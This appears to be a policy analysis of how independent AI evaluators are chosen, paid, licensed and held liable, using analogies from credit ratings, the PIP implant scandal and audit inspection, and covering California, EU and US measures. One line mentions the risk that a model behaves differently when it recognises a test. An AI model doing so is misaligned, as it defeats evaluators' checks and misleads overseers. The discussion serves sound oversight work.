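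Such a licence makes losing users' trust less damaging to an evaluator. Suppose 25% of an evaluator's income depends on users' trust and 75% on the legal permission that its reports confer. As before, users have a 30% chance of discovering a lenient report. If an exposed evaluator loses only the 25%, honest reporting is more profitable only when no client supplies more than 7.5% of its income. If the state withdraws the evaluator's approval in half of exposed cases, the limit rises to 19%, and if it always does so, to 30%. A government that creates the demand for evaluations therefore also has to impose much of the penalty for lenient reports.

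In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) estimated what the permission is worth. In 2003 the SEC recognised the ratings of DBRS, which had already been rating many companies. Borrowing costs then fell by about 0.39 percentage points for each step by which DBRS rated a company above the other agencies. On $500 million of debt, one step would save about $2 million a year. The effect was larger near the boundary between investment and speculative grades, where the rules mattered most. This supports Partnoy's explanation over the possibility that investors simply took the SEC's recognition as a sign of quality.

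The financial crisis supports him only in part. Banks had needed ratings for their capital calculations, and the official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. But regulators had relied on ratings for decades without a failure on this scale, and ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up much better under similar rules. The regulatory licence probably weakened the punishment for bad ratings, while the temptation to issue them came from complex securities and high fees.

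California legislators nearly created a regulatory licence for AI. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described a bill, SB 813, that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by any model that an approved private body had certified. A developer facing a possible $500 million lawsuit would have wanted that certificate even if it revealed little about the model. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators eventually dropped both the immunity and a weaker version, in which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

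### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. It could sell them across Europe because the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing and making implants. Under European rules, a manufacturer chose and paid its own certifier from among dozens of officially approved bodies.

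TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The fraud ended only in 2010, when the French regulator investigated reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, about 300,000 or more women had received them. TÜV Rheinland, which said that PIP had deceived it, remains an approved certification body.

Stricter inspectors might well have become suspicious earlier. In 2000, American officials visited PIP's factory because the company was exporting saline implants to the United States, and they listed at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. They were inspecting a different product, so they might still have missed the problem with the silicone implants.

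The certificate also covered less than patients probably assumed. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence of a problem. An AI auditor could do a similarly limited check, confirming that a developer has a sensible written procedure for testing models without testing a model or checking that staff follow it. The EU has since required certification bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

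In the PIP case, TÜV Rheinland was selling legal permission to trade, and the manufacturer chose and paid it, which fits Partnoy's argument. But deliberate fraud could also have fooled an inspector with no financial interest, so the case is weaker evidence for that argument than these facts suggest. It is stronger evidence that official approval of an evaluator cannot make up for a narrow scope and predictable visits.

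### Inspecting the auditors

American financial auditing is a more encouraging example. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose individual audits and read the auditors' working papers. It can fine a firm or revoke its registration. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds the board, so an audit firm cannot dismiss its inspector or cut the inspector's budget.

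Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, unlike the plants under the new arrangement in Gujarat, so the PCAOB's record is a useful guide to what inspection can do when clients keep that choice.

Three studies suggest that the new regime helped:

- DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market between 2001 and 2008. The ones that left tended to be of lower quality, and their former clients got better audits from their successors.
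- Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.
- Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits or losses after a company's auditor came under the inspection regime. Investors apparently relied on the accounts more.

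The first two studies rely partly on the number of warnings, which can also rise when auditors issue unnecessary ones to protect themselves. The third is more relevant to users because it measures how investors reacted to audited information. However, other reforms took effect in the same years, and their effects are hard to separate completely.

Auditors are sometimes careless even though they are inspected. In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence in 39% of the audits inspected. The inspectors deliberately select many risky audits, and a lack of evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring former PCAOB staff. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019.

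Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Such a body could start by checking whether evaluators report their results accurately and disclose their limits. Judging whether they ran the right tests would be harder, because AI lacks long-established standards like those in accounting.

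### California's two laws

California adopted two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary form of accreditation in which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate suitable AI auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that an executive order of 18 September moved the deadline to 1 May 2027.

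Developers will continue to choose and pay these evaluators. SB 813 allows payment at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. This bans bonuses for favourable reports but doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to please a developer that might hire it again. The agency must create a procedure for suspending or removing evaluators, and must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Cybersecurity lapses could matter for a firm such as Irregular, whose tests let models reach the internet.

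The second law, AB 1405, creates a registration scheme that works more like a licence that is easy to get. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. Covered audits examine controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. They may include a review of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish, but probably not an ordinary test of a model's hacking ability.

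AB 1405 has clearer rules on employment with developers than the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard. People conducting an audit may not discuss a job with the developer during the audit. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the developer in the matter under audit. That rule would cover some of the recent jobs that AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment misses. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed this rule.

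The auditor must give the developer a report that describes what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A developer could therefore announce that a registered auditor had examined its controls without telling users about those omissions and gaps.

The state also does not promise to inspect auditors' work routinely. The agency may investigate after it receives a complaint, and can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Developers are unlikely to complain about leniency, and users often won't know about it, so enforcement depends heavily on reports from the auditor's own employees. AB 1405 protects employees who report violations and requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, which would give an investigator something to examine.

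Both laws state that official recognition is not an endorsement by the state. But AB 1405 requires auditors to display their registration number on advertisements, while the disclaimer only has to appear on the agency's website. Some readers will probably take the number as a sign of quality. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings, a California Chamber of Commerce witness said of an earlier draft that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust".

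### The expert group's recommendations

In his September executive order, California Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should go further, for example by requiring evaluators inside developers' offices. He released the resulting report, dated 16 November, on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

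Under a California proposal, evaluators would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or expertise. They would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. If a developer had removed evidence from a public report, an official could then still judge whether the conclusions were justified.

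CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group wants the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers. This proposal is among the most tentative, but it is the most important for evaluators' incentives because a strict evaluator would no longer lose work when a developer disliked its report. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that evaluators feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they can keep working with them.

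The group also suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay evaluators, to help fund a public computing service. At 10%, a developer would owe $200,000 on a $2 million evaluation but $50,000 on a $500,000 one, so the surcharge would reward developers for spending less on evaluation. A levy based on the developer's size, like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, would avoid this.

One of the four outside experts, Gillian Hadfield, had already argued publicly for licensed evaluators, together with the head of Fathom. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of SB 813. This is no reason to reject the group's recommendations, but not all of its members were new to the question.

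None of the recommendations is law, as Rob Wiblin noted in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* shortly before the legislature's return on 7 December. California has dropped compulsory audits before. A July 2025 version of SB 53, its main law on frontier AI, would have required annual audits from 2030, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that the delay would give the auditing industry time to grow. By September, legislators had removed the requirement to satisfy opponents, according to the committee's later analysis.

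### Europe and Washington

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can show that they comply. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such models. The two main exceptions are when a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when the developer searches early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find a qualified evaluator.

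The second exception makes the definition of "qualified" important, because a developer could appoint almost anyone if it is too loose, or truthfully say that nobody suitable was available if it is too strict. On 15 July 2026 the European AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a possible system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence.

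A score could be more useful than a list of approved evaluators, because the AI Office could then give less weight to reports from weakly qualified evaluators. The Commission says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" the system, so users may not see all of it. It also warns that its views may change.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would create licensed evaluators to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, who supports the bill, called for a committee vote in September. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill partly because it would create a market for independent evaluation and give insurers a basis for judging AI risks.

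Official oversight protects the public only if someone outside the company does enough of the checking. Freedman and Hadfield argue that AI should have the outside checks that exist in other dangerous industries, and point out that Boeing would not decide alone whether a faulty aircraft was ready to fly. Boeing is a less reassuring example than they suggest, because the American aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

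The White House accord of autumn 2026 is much weaker than the bill because it is voluntary. A developer could ignore it or choose a lenient evaluator without breaking any law.

| Measure | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks and removes evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (law) | The developer | The developer may, at market rates | A state agency can suspend or end a designation |
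| AB 1405 (law, audits covered from 2029) | The developer | The developer may, if the fee is reasonable | A state agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors |
| California's November proposals | The developer, or possibly the state | Developers, with a surcharge | The state can revoke licences |
| EU Code and planned scoring | The developer | Financial independence would affect the score | The AI Office would score evaluators |

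### Labels that show how deep an evaluation went

A licence applies to the evaluator rather than to each audit, and the same evaluator can do a quick test for one developer and a thorough investigation for another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a particular audit can justify.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
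|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the developer | The best current practice, and a proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the developer's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the relevant systems and processes more fully | Not yet feasible |
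| AAL-4 | Monitor continuously and rule out important deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Labels like these could prevent the kind of confusion that followed METR's early work on GPT-4. METR had so little access that its work would presumably have received no level, and readers would have seen this without studying the contract.

The level of an audit can greatly affect how much a clean result should reassure users. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is hiding a serious fault. If an AAL-1 audit would find 20% of such faults, a clean result lowers the risk only to about 26%. If an AAL-2 audit would find 75% of them, a clean result lowers it to about 10%. A user who mistook an AAL-1 audit for an AAL-2 audit would therefore estimate the risk at well under half its true level.

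Evaluators might exaggerate their level if they awarded it themselves, so an accrediting body would have to check a sample. Users could also mistake a high level for a good result. A system that fails an AAL-2 audit may be more dangerous than one that passes an AAL-1 audit, so a report should print the level and the conclusion together. Brundage and colleagues also want a conclusion to expire automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, for example because the developer has changed the model.

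California considered a simpler version of this idea. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2026 draft of SB 813 had a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither. Two standards would have given developers a reason to aim above the minimum, although they would have measured the system's safety as well as the depth of the audit.

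### Liability and defensive reports

Courts can punish a careless evaluator even if its clients do not. SB 813 does not settle when someone harmed by an AI system could sue the evaluator. In lawsuits over harm that a system caused, it treats an audit that followed a recognised standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer gets some legal benefit from an audit, but not the immunity that legislators first considered.

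The size and type of an evaluator's liability matter. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million, and careful work leaves a 1% chance that it misses a fault that causes $1 billion of damage. If the law made the evaluator pay for all the damage whenever it missed such a fault, even a careful evaluator would expect to lose $10 million, five times its fee, and no sensible evaluator would take the job.

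Now suppose the evaluator pays only if a court finds it negligent, and never more than $50 million. Courts find a careless evaluator negligent half the time and wrongly blame a careful one 10% of the time. On average, the evaluator would pay $750,000 in damages if it were careless and $50,000 if it were careful. Careless work would save it $400,000 but add $700,000 in damages, so it does better to be careful. The example depends on courts being able to recognise careless work, which will be difficult while experts still disagree about methods.

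Credit rating agencies show how evaluators can react to sudden liability. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to lawsuits over ratings that issuers included in official sales documents, so the agencies refused to let issuers include them. Some securities could not legally go on sale without those ratings, and the market stalled briefly until SEC staff waived the requirement. As described earlier, the agencies also gave more false warnings after the law passed.

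An AI evaluator could protect itself by answering only narrow questions, following the most common checklist and attaching so many warnings that readers learn little. If courts treat the usual tests as proof of care, evaluators will also have less reason to invent better ones and will be more likely to make the same errors. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally protecting good-faith auditing that follows established best practice. That seems reasonable if "best practice" means honest reporting, adequate records and disclosure of limits rather than a fixed set of tests.

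Compulsory audits can make developers more defensive. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state legislator behind AB 1405, worries instead that developers will test voluntarily just to reassure the public. A law could require an audit and the publication of its limits but leave the evaluator free to investigate unexpected problems.

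### Who a licence would keep out

Stricter entry requirements can remove bad evaluators, as seems to have happened when small audit firms left the American market, but they can also leave too few good ones. After the PIP breast implant scandal, the EU made its rules for medical device certifiers much tougher. Too few certifiers qualified in time to recheck all existing devices, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to avoid shortages.

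AI evaluation is probably more vulnerable to such a shortage because the field is small and specialised. If only two evaluators were qualified to test AI systems for biological weapons risks, a developer could still pressure each by threatening to hire the other. The regulator might hesitate to revoke either of their licences because only one evaluator would be left to do the work, which would make its threats to revoke them less credible.

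Registration fees could also favour large firms. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a university laboratory might decide not to register. The state may not pass on the full cost, and the final scheme may be cheaper.

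AB 1405 also lets licensed accountants follow their profession's standards instead of the bill's rules on independence and competence. Those standards are well developed for conflicts of interest and for checking records, but much less useful for finding out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for particular specialities, which would avoid some of this. A small biology laboratory could qualify to test for biological dangers without proving that it can audit a whole company. A new evaluator could begin with low-risk tests, or work under an established evaluator, while inspectors checked a sample of its results. The regulator could demand more from evaluators whose mistakes would matter most.
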